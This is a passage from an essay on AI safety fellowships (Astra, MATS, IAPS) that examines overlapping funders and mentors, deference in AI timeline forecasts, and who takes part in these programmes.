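| IAPS | Research on AI policy | Astra, its own fellowship | Banerjee |

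Coefficient Giving supplies money as well as 13 of Astra's 34 listed strategy mentors. Another five mentors come from the Safe AI Forum, four from the AI Futures Project and three from IAPS, so four organisations supply 25 of the 34. Coefficient Giving also employed Joe Carlsmith when he wrote the report on scheming that Redwood's students read.

Some people also hold roles at several organisations. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, also chooses grants on the funding platform Manifund and advises Pivotal, another fellowship. He co-founded and sits on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which hosts Astra's second site.

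A fellow who thinks her mentor's forecasts are badly wrong may have to say so to someone who could hire her, recommend her or fund her next project. None of this shows that anyone has punished a fellow for disagreeing. Hiring fellows also has an advantage, since an employer learns far more about someone by watching her work for three months than by reading her résumé.

### Whose timelines are they?

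Academic critics see the training and the forecasting as parts of one system. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that a single community has formed around AI safety and sustains itself through online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It opens with the example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career based on what she learns there, and later finds that the same community is influencing policymakers. The argument explains how beliefs could spread from readings to jobs, but correct beliefs could spread in the same way.

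Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more directly that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, groupthink can be mistaken for truth. It reports a complaint from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. It also quotes a paper warning that a small group of overlapping authors, already worried about AI, may read too much into signs of scheming. Transformer declares an interest, as Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

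These examples are mostly about technical research. There is also some direct evidence of deference on timelines, though it is old. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asked its readers to take a survey, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong did so in October 2022. Each could name up to three people whose views they relied on. The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. Respondents relied much less on Metaculus or on surveys of AI experts.

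The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views seemed to depend on similar assumptions. Someone who relied on all three therefore had fewer than three independent sources. But the respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. They also answered before ChatGPT existed, and no later survey seems to have measured the influence of *AI 2027*.

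Deference makes a crowd's forecast less reliable than its size suggests. If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their forecasts is only as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a fellow asks 20 people over lunch when AGI will arrive. If ρ is 0.1, their answers are worth about seven independent forecasts. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 1.9, and asking a thousand people would raise that only to 2. She would do better to find one person who had started from different assumptions.

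Newcomers may not know where to look for that person. Qureshi was new to AI safety when she compiled a list of people's predictions, and she noticed that her sample leaned heavily one way. She suspected this was because the people she had heard of first were those most worried about AI in the near future. To correct for this, she sought out the economist Robin Hanson. The starred readings in Redwood's first week lean the same way as her original sample.

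As a simple remedy, the survey's promoter proposed that people say where their forecast dates come from. A listener learns little from "Median 2040" alone. One alternative suggested in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* is to admit that you spent half an hour putting your own numbers into someone else's model and don't know whether you accept its assumptions. Students do much the same with the AI Futures Project's web app.

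### Replies to the charge

People who look at the same good evidence should reach similar conclusions, so agreement isn't always a sign of groupthink. The field expected fast AI progress in the short term, and so far it has been more accurate than the superforecasters, who were more cautious. But this supports only the assumptions that have been tested. Nobody can yet score the field's views on scheming or the speed of takeoff, and fellows learn those views from the same people.

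Opinion on dates also varies more than critics imply. Only half the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected human-level AI by 2030, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters have differed by more than two years on when AI could replace a company's programmers.

Some of the teaching discourages deference. In Redwood's scheming exercise, students give two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one all things considered. The gap between them partly measures how far a student relies on other people. Experienced forecasters make the same distinction. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* usually gives probabilities closer to his own view than to the one he reaches after considering others' opinions, so that people don't end up copying each other. He admits he can't fully separate the two, since his own view comes from talking to many people.

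Mentors also differ in what they study. The MATS stream on political institutions and machine minds has little to do with extrapolating time horizons. Strong candidates for the forecasting track have come from history, philosophy, economics and security studies. But MATS requires every fellow to be motivated to contribute to AI safety, so the mentors and fellows disagree mostly about how AI will become dangerous and what to do about it, and less about whether AI safety is worth a career.

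Working closely together also has benefits. Martin Soto, who went from Astra to the UK AI Security Institute, valued "endless conversations" with his mentor and everyone else in the building. Alex Altair, a researcher who was hiring for a small team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This makes the network efficient but hard for outsiders to enter.

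A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* defends the narrow focus on different grounds. He argues that effective altruists, with only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, can reasonably stake their effort on one very important possibility that others neglect. He would still like people in the movement to be as comfortable stressing their uncertainty as they once were. His argument justifies working on fast AI progress even at a modest probability, but it doesn't justify raising that probability because everyone nearby is working on it.

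A programme could check whether it narrows opinion by asking fellows, on the first and last days, for a probability distribution over the date of AGI's arrival. If their medians converged more than those of similar applicants who were not admitted, the programme would be a likely cause. The comparison group is necessary because news about AI can also make people's views converge.

### Who takes part

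Published information about participants is incomplete, and the lists of fellows don't include their views on AI timelines. Sceptics of rapid progress are probably rare among participants, since someone who thinks advanced AI is 50 years away has little reason to spend months preparing for it. A programme that wanted sceptics would have to recruit them deliberately and pay them to argue their case.

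Many MATS fellows are early in their careers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of that cohort's 63 scholars were still studying for a degree. IAPS's 27 fellows in 2025 were more varied, and included a lawyer, a physicist, a mathematician and a former head of a British Treasury team. At least six of them had already held another fellowship in AI safety or governance.

IAPS recruits from a narrower range of regions. Only one of the 27 biographies lists a current role with an organisation outside North America and Europe, an advisory post at an Indian civic technology group. Biographies don't always give people's origins, so this count understates the variety, but few of these fellows seem to have come from institutions in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

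Travel and visa rules are part of the reason. Astra helps with some US visas but rarely considers remote fellows. IAPS plans to take up to 45 people in spring 2027 and lets them work remotely from many countries. But it can't sponsor US or British work visas, and everyone must attend the first two weeks in Washington.

Institutions elsewhere have started their own programmes, mostly in policy. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, welcomed its first policy fellows in August 2025 to connect AI research with other disciplines (Mila, 2025). At Strathmore University in Kenya, CIPIT's *Launch of AI Policy Fellowship* describes a 2025 course for policymakers, regulators and other officials. Neither programme is for forecasters, nor was the 2024 fellowship in Mexico City.

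Free remote courses have done more to open up AI futurism itself. An official in Nairobi can now take Lens Academy's forecasting course without a visa, a reference or a stipend. But the course takes its readings from Redwood's list, so she will start from much the same assumptions as a fellow in Berkeley, without the same chances to meet mentors and argue with them in person.
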